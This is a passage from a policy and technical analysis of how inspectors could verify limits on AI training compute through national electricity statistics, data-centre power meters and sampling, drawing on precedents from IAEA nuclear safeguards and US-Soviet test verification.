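| Carbon dioxide | 7.9 million tonnes | 0.9 tonnes per MWh |
| Customers' payments | 4.4 billion yuan | 0.5 yuan per kWh |

Standard coal is an accounting unit with a fixed heat content, and the conversion to raw coal is the one Sinton used. The 300 grams per kWh is well above the 122.9 grams the NBS uses to convert electricity into coal, because the NBS counts only the energy in the electricity itself. A coal plant turns about 41% of its fuel's heat into electricity and loses the rest. A gas plant with 55% efficiency would instead burn about 1.5 billion cubic metres of gas.

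If a state removed the site's 8.76 TWh a year from its consumption and generation figures but not the coal burned to produce it, its plants would appear to burn more coal per kilowatt-hour. At a single 2 GW plant running at full power, the apparent rate would double from 300 to 600 grams, which no engineer would believe. China's thermal plants together generated 584.1 TWh in July 2026 (Buckton, 2026, *China's clean-energy boom runs into the limits of its power grid*). Leaving out the site's 0.74 TWh for that month would raise their average only from 300 to 300.4 grams.

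Lowering the coal figure as well would shift the discrepancy to the mines, railways and stockpiles. The unreported coal could be recorded as added to stocks for a year or so, but a verifier can photograph a stockpile, and after five years it would need to hold some 18 million tonnes, about twice the record stock at the port of Qinhuangdao in 2012. The discrepancy would be much harder to see in national totals. China mined 4.83 billion tonnes of raw coal in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production in December 2025* (2026), so the site's 3.7 million tonnes a year would be less than 0.08% of output.

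These links are also unreliable from month to month. In July 2026, thermal output was 3.5% lower than a year earlier, a drop equivalent to about 28 GW, even though national consumption rose. Heavy rain had filled hydropower reservoirs, and thermal output in Hunan province fell by more than a fifth. An analyst who inferred a province's electricity use from its coal use that month would have been badly wrong.

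Non-thermal plants supplied 44% of the electricity China consumed in July, and that share has no fuel account to compare it with. Estimates of wind and solar output depend heavily on the curtailment rate, which is the share of available power that the grid does not accept. The official rate for the first half of 2026 was about 9%. Global Energy Monitor and CREA, which tried to include unreported cases, estimated just over 26%, or 360 TWh, as Buckton reports. The choice of rate changes the estimate of China's wind and solar output by more than 50 GW. The disagreement is harder to settle because the NEA stopped publishing monthly figures for each province in March 2026.

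### How large a gap must be before it means anything

A 1 GW site would have made up about 0.07% of the 1,040 TWh that China consumed in July 2026. Whether a verifier could notice an omission of that size depends on how accurate the other figures are.

Suppose the verifier has two totals for the same year, one for supply and one for use, after allowing for losses and trade. Each is about 10,000 TWh, roughly China's annual consumption. Assume that each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5%, or 50 TWh, and that the two errors are independent. These error rates are assumptions for illustration, not measurements of Chinese data. The standard deviation of the gap between the totals is then

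√(50² + 50²) ≈ 71 TWh.

The verifier must decide how large a gap will trigger an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5% of honest years, it should set the line 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at 116 TWh. A real omission of exactly 116 TWh would cross that line only half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. To catch 95% of violations, the omission must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

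3.29 × 71 ≈ 230 TWh, or a steady load of about 27 GW.

That is more than 25 times the power of the computing equipment at the largest site in Epoch AI's catalogue. A 1 GW site would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6.4%, so the check is nearly useless for a site of that size.

Under the same assumptions, the smallest detectable load is always about 2.3% of an area's total, so the check can detect smaller loads in smaller areas. The table applies this percentage to several places, using 2021 consumption for Fujian and 2023 consumption for the city of Guangzhou.

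| Area | Annual total | Detectable omission | As a steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, rounded | 10,000 TWh | 230 TWh | 27 GW |
| Fujian | 284 TWh | 6.6 TWh | 750 MW |
| Guangzhou | 121 TWh | 2.8 TWh | 320 MW |
| A region of 50 TWh | 50 TWh | 1.2 TWh | 130 MW |
| A district of 3.8 TWh | 3.8 TWh | 0.09 TWh | 10 MW |

In a region that uses 50 TWh a year, a 1 GW site would therefore be impossible to miss. To find a 10 MW site, the verifier would need separate balances for areas that use less than 4 TWh a year. China would have to be divided into more than 2,500 such areas, and only the grid companies have the readings needed to calculate a balance for each.

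Local figures are better only if the verifier also has good readings at the region's borders. Suppose 200 TWh flows into a region, 150 TWh flows out and customers use the other 50 TWh. With a 0.5% error on each of the three figures, the smallest load the verifier can detect rises from 130 to about 480 MW, because most of the error comes from electricity that only passes through. Provinces that export a lot of power have a similar problem.

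Monitoring for longer improves detection only slowly. Over four years, a constant load accounts for four times as much missing electricity as in one year, while independent random errors only double, so the detectable load in the national example falls from 27 GW to about 13 GW. At that rate, a verifier would need roughly 700 years to find a 1 GW site. Longer monitoring would not reduce a systematic error, such as one from a meter type that always reads slightly low.

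### Gaps in China's published totals

Official figures already disagree by more than most data centres use. The table's annual generation figures come from the NBS series in CEIC's *China Electricity Summary* for 2022 and 2023, and from Enerdata for 2025. The consumption figures are the NEA's, as reported in Yang's *National Electricity Use Expected to Grow 6% in 2023*, Hu's *Electricity Use per Unit of GDP Falls 18% in Ten Years*, and S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The figures for May 2024 are the ones Myllyvirta reconciled.

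| Period | Generation (TWh) | Consumption (TWh) | Generation minus consumption | As a steady load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,849 | 8,637 | +212 TWh | +24 GW |
| 2023 | 9,456 | 9,220 | +236 TWh | +27 GW |
| May 2024 | 718 | 775 | −57 TWh | −77 GW |
| 2025 | 9,716 | 10,368 | −652 TWh | −74 GW |

The sign of the gap changes because the generation figures cover different plants. The 2025 figure leaves out companies that generate power mainly for themselves, and the monthly survey behind the May 2024 figure missed small producers. A verifier who ignored coverage could change the gap by 100 GW by picking another series.

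Even the 2023 figures do not fully reconcile. Myllyvirta put average transmission losses that year at 4.5%, or about 425 TWh, but generation exceeded consumption by only 236 TWh. The NEA may count some losses as consumption, as Fujian appears to, or the generation total may still be incomplete. Counting losses as consumption changes the total by almost 50 GW on average, so an agreement would have to define consumption before anyone calculated a discrepancy.

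Once the definitions are fixed, changes in the gap may be more informative than its size. The gap grew by about 25 TWh between 2022 and 2023, and growth of the whole system would account for nearly 15 TWh of that. The remaining 10 TWh is close to the rounding in the 2023 consumption figure. If the two series had independent errors of 0.5%, the gap would typically shift by about 100 TWh a year. Two years are too few to establish much, but the gap is suspiciously steady if the figures come from separate measurements. Either the errors are much smaller than 0.5%, which would help a verifier, or the two series share some of their sources, which would make comparing them a weaker check.

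Some energy accounts appear to share sources. According to the Guangzhou Bureau of Statistics, the local branch of the grid company supplied the consumption figures in the city's yearbook, so comparing the yearbook with the grid company's own figures would catch only copying errors. Ember's provincial estimates can't test the national total either, because Ember rescales them to add up to it.

A verifier could replace the host state's generation figure with its own satellite-based estimate, which would be independent but much less precise. If we also assume a 5% error for that estimate, the smallest detectable omission would rise to about 190 GW in a 10,000 TWh country and about 940 MW in a 50 TWh region. The main difficulty with balancing national accounts is that the precise figures mostly come from the party under suspicion, while the independent ones are too imprecise for finding a single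 site.

### Nuclear inspectors and missing material

Nuclear inspectors have worked with the same arithmetic for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines "material unaccounted for" as

starting stock + additions − removals − ending stock.

The amount of missing material should be zero in a store of sealed fuel rods, and any other result needs an explanation. It is almost never zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Inspectors therefore check whether the missing amount is larger than measurement error can explain. The IAEA expects an error of 0.2% of the material at uranium enrichment plants, 0.5% at plants that make plutonium fuel and 1% at plants that separate plutonium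 from spent fuel.

This test fails at large plants in the same way that an electricity balance fails in large countries. The physicist Edwin Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a standard the IAEA once used, under which the smallest loss inspectors could expect to detect was 3.29 times the relative error times the plant's throughput. The 3.29 comes from the same rates of 5% for false alarms and 5% for misses. For Japan's Rokkasho plant, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a detectable loss of 246 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. That is about 0.1% of Rokkasho's annual throughput, and a 1 GW site uses about the same share of China's electricity.

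The IAEA has since stopped using that standard. Lyman suspects the change helped to conceal how poor the results were, though he notes that others saw it as an attempt to tighten the rules.

He also argues that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms in exchange for catching more diversions. That might be reasonable at a plutonium plant, but it would barely help a verifier in the national electricity example. A verifier that raised an alarm whenever supply exceeded use by any amount would accuse an honest state in half of all years and catch a 1 GW site in about 55% of them.

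Accounting discrepancies have taken years to resolve. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator said the material was stuck inside the equipment, but resisted cutting the equipment open until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and announced in November 1996 that the missing amount was below 10 kg.

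The leak at Britain's Thorp plant is a more encouraging example. Solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a broken pipe for months. Several safety indicators were faulty, and the staff who kept the material accounts were the first to notice a problem, eight months after the leak began. So a material balance can reveal a loss that other systems have missed, although nobody at Thorp was trying to hide it.

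The IAEA distinguishes between a state that removes material and leaves the shortfall in its books, hoping it will pass as measurement error, and one that falsifies the books so that they balance. Statistical tests work only against the first. To detect falsified records, inspectors have to measure the containers themselves and compare the results with the operator's declarations. Electricity is harder to verify than plutonium in this respect, because inspectors can reweigh a container but have only records of the electricity used last year.

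Inspectors don't have to measure every container. The IAEA's formula for the number they should check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose a country has 1,000 customers above 10 MW and the verifier accepts a 5% chance of missing a false entry. If ten entries are false, it needs to visit 259 customers to find at least one. If only one entry is false, it must visit 950. Random sampling is efficient against widespread cheating, but a state with a single undeclared site needs only one false entry.

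Electricity is easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. The accounts of declared plants don't cover a secret reactor at all, but an undeclared data centre on the public grid draws from the same system as every other user, so its consumption is part of the grid's total even if it is mislabelled.

### Whether consistent falsification is too costly

The main argument for cross-checking is that a state cannot easily falsify many separate records at once. The consumption figure, the customer's bill, the dispatcher's log, the plant's fuel purchases and the railway's freight records come from different offices, and somebody in each would have to change a figure or ignore a mismatch. Baker and colleagues include the staff of energy suppliers among the people who might know about undeclared computing. They think that whether such people expose a violation depends on the number and loyalty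 of the accomplices.

The number of accomplices matters a great deal if they act independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance a year of telling a foreign government. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 18% with 20 accomplices, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. But the real chances are neither equal nor independent. A government would choose people it trusts and watch them closely. Most would know only that a superior had asked for a correction, and a railway clerk who saw an odd tonnage would have no reason to connect it with data centres.

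One owner may also control many of the accounts. Where the state runs the statistics office and owns the grid company, the largest generators, the coal mines and the railway, it can order all of them to report figures that agree. The local officials who hid Chinese coal production in the late 1990s left much of that coal in the consumption figures, a mistake that a central government could more easily avoid. In Sinton's view, consistency makes energy figures more persuasive but does not guarantee that they are true.

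The work needed to falsify electricity data depends mostly on what the verifier asks for. A few people can prepare a false national total once a year. But if the verifier receives hourly readings for every substation, along with each power plant's output and fuel deliveries, the false figures must agree in thousands of places, including on days when a line failed or a plant broke down. Detailed data are therefore useful even when they all come from the host state.

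A state that can see which records the verifier is comparing can first alter them so that they agree. To limit this for AI training data, Baker and colleagues suggest that the party under inspection hand over a hash of each record before the verifier picks which records to examine. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The same procedure would work for substation readings. The host state could keep most of the readings private, but it would have to finish any falsification before it knew which ones the verifier would examine.

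These checks don't help if the state reports the right totals but mislabels the customer. If it recorded a data centre as a chemical plant, the coal, freight and payments would all be genuine. A verifier could use sales and shipping records to compare the plant's chemical output with its supposed electricity use, but it would first have to suspect the plant. Baker and colleagues think AI chips are easier to account for than electricity, partly because high-end chips have fewer other uses. A missing batch of 10,000 such chips would itself be suspicious.

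The UN layout also obscures electricity use at military sites, because it puts defence in a residual category with other unspecified users. Even a country that followed the layout fully would report military consumption only as part of a larger total.

### Records that the host state does not control

A few energy accounts are kept by people outside the host state's control. When China imports coal, the exporting country also records the shipment. China imported 490 million tonnes in 2025, according to Enerdata, or about 9% of the coal it mined and imported together. If China understated those imports, its suppliers' customs figures could reveal it, but exporters have no record of the other 91%, which is mined in China. The fuel for a 1 GW site would also be under 1% of the imports, and cargoes that leave in December and arrive in January can cause differences of that size between the two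 countries' annual figures.

Some records available outside China are more precise than satellite estimates, but each covers only a small part of the country's electricity system. Neighbouring grids record cross-border power, which is very little of China's supply. In the National Bureau of Statistics figures for 2022, the electricity available for use was 13 TWh less than production, which implies net exports of about 0.15% of production. Foreign shareholders and lenders can see a power company's sales and fuel costs, and foreign manufacturers know how many turbines and transformers they have delivered.

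These checks would be much more useful in a small state that generates all its electricity from imported gas. If such a state used 50 TWh a year, a 1 GW data centre would add more than a sixth to its gas purchases. The suppliers would have invoices for that gas, and the host state could not alter them.

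## Meters and sealed instruments installed by inspectors

Few large countries import enough of their fuel for a foreign supplier's invoices to reveal a data centre. A verifier that wants records the host state did not produce can instead ask to install its own electricity meter. But the host state controls the building, the cables and usually the grid beyond them, and its staff would be alone with the meter for most of the year. Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar conditions for decades.

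### Trusting a device in someone else's building

The IAEA leaves cameras, radiation detectors and other sensors running in nuclear plants for months with no inspector present. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), inspectors visited about every 90 days, so the agency first ran each unattended system on simulated signals for at least that long at its Vienna headquarters. Independent specialists also examined the seals and monitoring systems for weaknesses.

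At the plant, the recording computer sits in a cabinet that shows damage if anyone forces it open, and a backup power supply covers short outages. Inspectors close the cabinet with a seal, which ensures that they will later find out if someone breaks it but can't stop anyone who has wire cutters.

The simplest seal is a metal cap over the ends of a loop of wire. Each cap has random scratches and smears of solder on its inside surface. An inspector eventually takes the seal back to Vienna, where the agency's staff compare those marks with earlier images to check that nobody has swapped the cap. Staff were checking about 20,000 seals a year. This method is cheap, but the agency may learn of a broken seal months late and not know when it broke.

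An electronic seal solves that problem. It sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records the time and length of any interruption. If someone opens the housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to sign its data, so it can no longer produce a valid record.

Those signatures also protect readings on their way to Vienna. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can calculate for a given message, so it no longer matches if anyone changes the message. Each message also includes a counter or a time, so nobody can pass off an old reading as new. By 2010 the IAEA had connected 233 camera and radiation systems to Vienna. Computers there collected data on batteries and faults every night, so technicians could often deal with a problem before it left a gap in the record.

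A signature proves which device sent a reading, but not that the device measured the right thing. On a high-voltage line, transformers beside the meter reduce the current and voltage to levels it can handle, and the meter scales the result back up. Inspectors would therefore have to test and seal the transformers and wiring as well as the meter.

Seals and signatures may not be enough against a government with technical experts and plenty of time. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that unguarded hardware is free of tampering. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment continuously and that inspectors examine random samples of it.

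Random sampling is as poor at catching a single altered meter as it is at catching a single false customer record. If inspectors took apart a random 5% of their meters every three months, one altered meter would have an 81% chance of going undetected for a year. Continuous guarding is therefore most valuable where a state needs to alter only one device.

### A reactor's power from its cooling water

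The closest nuclear precedent for a data-centre power meter is the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor, which the IAEA uses at research reactors. These reactors mainly produce neutrons for experiments, but an operator could also make plutonium by placing undeclared uranium inside one, according to an IAEA article. PNNL, a US government laboratory, notes that some reactor cores have room for so many fuel assemblies and other items that inspectors would have trouble noticing an extra one.

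If inspectors know the reactor's power, they can calculate an upper limit on how much plutonium it could have made. As a rule of thumb, a reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about 1 gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. To make 8 kg, the amount the IAEA tries to detect, it would need 320 days at 25 MW or about 4.4 years at 5 MW. Similarly, metering a data centre's power would let inspectors calculate an upper limit on how much computing it could have done.

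The monitor measures how fast water flows through the reactor's main cooling loop and how much the reactor heats it. The power is

power = flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise.

If 500 kg of water passes each second and warms by 10°C, the reactor is giving off 500 × 4.2 × 10 = 21,000 kW, or 21 MW. Adding up the readings over time gives the total energy. The IAEA uses that total to calculate how much plutonium the reactor could have produced, and can then compare the result with the operator's declaration.

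An earlier IAEA instrument, for nuclear power plants, measured neutrons instead. *A New Instrument for the Confirmation of Declared Power Histories*, by Dowdy, Robba and colleagues, describes a detector placed outside the reactor's shield. The number of neutrons that leak through the shield rises in proportion to the reactor's power, so inspectors could calibrate the detector against a power level they had confirmed. This works less well at a research reactor, because the operator can rearrange the core and change the radiation around it. A water measurement does not depend on the core's layout, and an electricity meter likewise measures power the same way whichever chips are in the building.

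The IAEA manual does not give the water monitor's accuracy or name the reactors that have one. A research reactor at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, licensed to run at 20 MW, shows how difficult it can be to measure a reactor's power accurately. *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017) reports that one of the operator's heat measurements showed about 29 MW, partly because the temperature sensors did not reach far enough into the pipe. After the staff replaced the sensor housings, the reading was 20 MW, give or take 3 MW. Sensors in another cooling loop had drifted, and the staff identified the faulty ones only by testing them in a bath of known temperature.

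The measurement at that reactor was 45% too high even though nobody there was trying to mislead anyone. The IAEA's own monitor may well be more accurate, but any method that relies on a temperature difference is sensitive to small temperature errors. If the rise is 10°C, an error of 1°C changes the calculated power by a tenth. Good commercial electricity meters have errors of around 0.2%. Even after the repairs, the reactor's margin of error was 75 times as large.

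### American and Soviet instruments at the test sites

Most of the IAEA's experience comes from states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China let it inspect only the facilities they have offered. For an AI agreement among great powers, the more relevant precedent may be a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions.

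The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to check the limit. The American government wanted to place a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, so how fast the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. American officials estimated the error at about 30%. The Soviet government preferred to rely on seismic waves, which instruments can record from far away.

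The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty finally entered into force that December.

Those rules included a way to examine equipment that neither side trusted. The visitors brought two identical sets. The hosts chose one for the visitors to use and kept the other to inspect. A visitor who had added a hidden function to one set would risk handing that set over for inspection. The hosts could also fit devices that kept the cables from picking up secrets about the bomb.

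The experiment shows that two hostile governments could accept each other's sensors at some of their most secret military sites. Measuring an explosion is easier to arrange than metering a data centre, though, because everyone knows when it will happen and the visitors can stay with their instruments. The two governments also accepted longer monitoring under a missile treaty. American inspectors kept watch outside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

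### When the host state removes the instruments

North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactor and related plants at Yongbyon, and the IAEA used seals and cameras to monitor the freeze. In December 2002, after the agreement had broken down, the government asked the agency to remove this equipment. Within days, North Korean staff started cutting the seals and disabling the cameras. The last inspectors left on 31 December, and ten days later the government announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

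The IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is and what has happened to it. Some of the broken seals had secured about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and the agency could no longer say where the rods were. But the refusal was public and dated, so every government knew within days that the freeze was over, although none managed to stop what followed.

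In Iran the monitoring ended more gradually. Under a 2015 agreement, the IAEA monitored enrichment plants and the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the extra access promised in that agreement. For a time the cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and said it would release them only if sanctions were lifted. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge production and could not restore it.

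Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants until Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. The following month, an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Some inspections later resumed at undamaged sites, but in November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for five months. Its last estimate was about 440 kg enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

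From 2022 to 2025 the IAEA therefore had good measurements at declared plants but could not say how many centrifuges Iran might have installed elsewhere. If a verifier with meters at every declared data centre lost track of the chips, its readings would likewise be accurate but would not show whether the host state had built another site.

A gap in monitoring would also be more urgent under an AI agreement. North Korea needed months to extract plutonium from its fuel rods, but a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at full rated speed could reach the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in 1.2 days. The forbidden run could be over before governments agreed on what a missing signal meant. The agreement would have to say in advance how soon inspectors may return after a meter stops reporting, and what happens if the host state turns them away.

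An interruption is a clear sign of refusal only if ordinary breakdowns are rare. Cankaya warns that a state will be less afraid of cheating if it can plausibly blame a malfunction, while a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. If a verifier had one meter on each of 4,000 supply lines and each meter failed once in 20 years, there would be 200 failures a year. If every line had two meters that failed independently, both meters on the same line would fail in the same week only about once in five years across the whole system. The IAEA often uses two different devices where nuclear material is hard to reach, and chooses devices that are unlikely to fail from the same cause.

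### From a power reading to a ceiling on computing

Baker and colleagues propose sensors that would record power, temperature or electromagnetic signals in declared data centres. Power is the easiest of these to measure. A few standard meters could cover a whole site, and meters on each server or rack would give more detail. Measuring each chip separately might require changes to server design.

Suppose the meters at a site show a steady 100 MW. Cooling and other overheads use some of it. If the whole site uses 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment, the computing equipment draws

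100 ÷ 1.2 = 83 MW.

At 1.3 kW each, that would power about 64,000 H100s. A 0.2% meter error is 0.2 MW, enough to power about 150 H100s. The other steps in the calculation can introduce much larger errors.

| What the verifier gets wrong | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The meter reads 0.2% too low | About 150 H100s |
| The overhead factor is 1.2, not 1.25 | About 2,600 H100s |
| The overhead factor is 1.2, not 1.4 | About 9,200 H100s |
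| The chips do 50% more computing per megawatt than H100s | 32,000 H100-equivalents |

The verifier could avoid assuming an overhead factor by metering the computing halls separately from the cooling. To find out how much computing each megawatt can do, it also needs to know which chips are inside, so a meter is much more useful with a chip inventory. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave.

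Together, the inventory and the meter reading show the maximum computation a site could have performed. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 64,000 of them could perform at most 5.5 × 10^24 in a day, more than five times the draft treaty's limit for a single training run. The site could reach that limit in a little over four hours, and even the 150 chips within the meter's error could reach it in about 76 days. For a site that is supposed to be shut down or running at a tenth of its capacity, the maximum may be enough to judge compliance. For a busy site that is allowed to run existing AI models, it is of little use unless the verifier can also account for the work the chips did.

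Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do that accounting. In the simplest, the verifier uses the meters to count how many hours the chips were active, then calculates how many hours the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful calculations. In a 30-day month, 64,000 chips provide 46 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares work that took 6 × 10^25 operations, and other checks confirm that figure. At a utilisation of 50%, which is common in training, the declared work would take 33 million chip-hours. The other 13 million would be enough for 2.3 × 10^25 undeclared operations, or 23 times the limit.

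But if the operator's software achieved only 36% utilisation, the declared work would explain all 46 million hours. An honest but inefficient operator would therefore appear to be hiding more than a quarter of its computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator improve its software. This would remove the false alarm but would also give a rival technical help.

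Another of their methods estimates the number of operations directly from the power reading. The verifier would need to know how many operations the chips perform per unit of energy. That figure varies with the type of work, the clock speed and the temperature. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, and the repeated work uses electricity without adding to the declared total. The agreement could limit this repetition, but that would make training less efficient.

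The remaining method compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected large training runs from a whole facility's power readings in tests on simulated data.

Cankaya doubts that totals are the right thing to verify. A verifier cannot tell from the number of operations used in training whether a developer tested a model before release or used it for a forbidden purpose. This is a fair objection to power metering for agreements about how companies use AI, but it has less force for an agreement that limits the amount of computing, because energy physically limits that amount.

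### Covering every supply line

A large data centre usually has more than one grid connection, as well as backup generators and batteries. A verifier that overlooked a 10 MW supply would miss enough power for about 7,700 H100s, fifty times its meter's error on a 100 MW reading. A more accurate meter would not correct this, so it is more important for inspectors to know every route by which electricity can enter the building.

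Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors look for unmetered cables and generators, and compare the meter readings with the size of the cooling and electrical equipment and with the heat the site gives off. On-site generation can be substantial; aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site, for example, showed 35 gas turbines.

The IAEA has a procedure for this kind of check, called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a plant with the plans its operator has declared. They scan some sensitive areas with lasers during construction and again on later visits, looking for changes as small as a few millimetres. They can also use ground-penetrating radar to search for hidden structures. Inspectors could make a baseline scan of a new data centre before the builders close the floors and walls. Thousands of existing data centres have no such scan, so inspectors would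 have to rely on the operators' drawings and what they could still see.

Meters inside the building provide another check, because the power entering the site must equal the power its equipment uses plus losses. If these two totals have independent errors of 0.2% each, the verifier could detect a discrepancy of about 0.9%, with the same 5% rates for false alarms and misses as in the national electricity balance. At a 100 MW site this is 0.9 MW, or roughly 700 H100s. The same kind of calculation for all of China gave 27 GW. The detectable discrepancy is smaller here partly because the meters are better, but mostly because the check covers one building instead of a whole country.

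### What a host state could object to

A government might suspect that the meter is a spying device, since hidden functions could let it collect far more than electricity data. Even a meter without hidden functions reveals something about what happens inside a data centre, such as when a company starts a large project and how busy its chips are. The National Security Agency objected to releasing water records from its data centre in Utah for much the same reason.

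Baker and colleagues answer that all parties should use the same simple, published meter design, perhaps one developed jointly. The host state could watch the devices being made, scan them on arrival and take a random sample apart. The meters would have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the stored data on site while the host's staff watched, as IAEA inspectors sometimes do.

If the verifier reads the data only on site, it might learn of a violation three months late. A compromise would be to keep the detailed readings in the building and send out only a signed message that the meter is working and the load is within the agreed limit. The host state could read each message before it left. Cankaya similarly proposes that sensors monitoring for unwanted radio or sound signals send the verifier only an alarm.

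A host state can rule out sabotage more easily for a power meter than for most other monitoring equipment. A sensor that fits around a cable measures the magnetic field of the current and has no switch that could cut the supply. If the meters have no internet connection, the verifier also could not send a command to many of them at once. Devices inside the servers would be harder for the state to accept, because a fault in one could damage expensive chips or interrupt their work.

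The inspectors themselves are another risk. Host states in nuclear arms control have managed this risk by escorting inspectors throughout their visits. A data centre could do the same, and an inspector who came to check a meter would rarely need to go near the computers that store a company's models. Cankaya would also let the host state require inspectors from varied backgrounds, who would watch one another.

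The objection about sovereignty has no technical answer. A government may refuse to let foreigners into its buildings, or admit them to commercial data centres but not military ones. In China, a meter that stores its own data would not need to connect to the isolated networks that control the grid, but the government would still have to approve any data leaving the country. The usual reply is that the other side would accept the same meters and visits. This may persuade a government that wants the agreement and fears that its rival will cheat, but it will not persuade one that expects to lose more from inspections than from having no agreement.

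If the parties exempted military sites, the verifier would have no upper bound on the computing done there, and a state could move work to them from the metered sites. The 1988 experiment is again encouraging, because both governments admitted foreign instruments to military test sites, but each did so for only one explosion and could prepare the site beforehand.

### Sites with no meter

Inspectors can install a meter only in a building they know about. The number of known sites looks manageable. In 2009 the IAEA carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 nuclear facilities. By the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a metering programme for data centres above 10 MW would be on a similar scale, even if the estimate missed many sites.

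The verifier could look for undeclared sites by putting its meters at substations instead. A substation supplies many customers, but a load of 10 MW or more often has its own line. A meter on each heavily used line would give the verifier its own list of large loads, including any that the utility had mislabelled or left out of its records. The list would not show what the customers were doing, so inspectors would still have to visit them. Substation meters would also miss a site that generated all its own power.

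The large number of substations would make them hard to monitor. China used electricity at an average rate of about 1,180 GW in 2025. If each local substation supplied 50 MW on average, there would be about 24,000 of them. A verifier with enough equipment for 500 substations could move it to randomly chosen substations every three months, but would have only about an 8% chance of reaching any particular one in a given year. If the state had ten undeclared sites on different substations, the chance of reaching at least one would be nearly 60%. The verifier could improve these odds by starting with places where satellite images show new power lines or large cooling equipment.

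The host state might find meters in substations harder to accept than meters in data centres. Substation readings cover homes, factories and military bases as well as computers, and a map of how power flows through the grid would be valuable to an enemy in wartime. The state might prefer to give inspectors a right to visit a limited number of suspicious buildings each year. The IAEA has a comparable right, called complementary access, in countries that have accepted its additional protocol, and uses it to check for undeclared nuclear activities.

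On such visits, nuclear inspectors can take samples from surfaces and detect minute traces of nuclear material after the material is gone. Electricity leaves no such trace, so inspectors looking for an undeclared data centre would have to arrive while the chips, or at least the cables and cooling equipment that served them, were still there.
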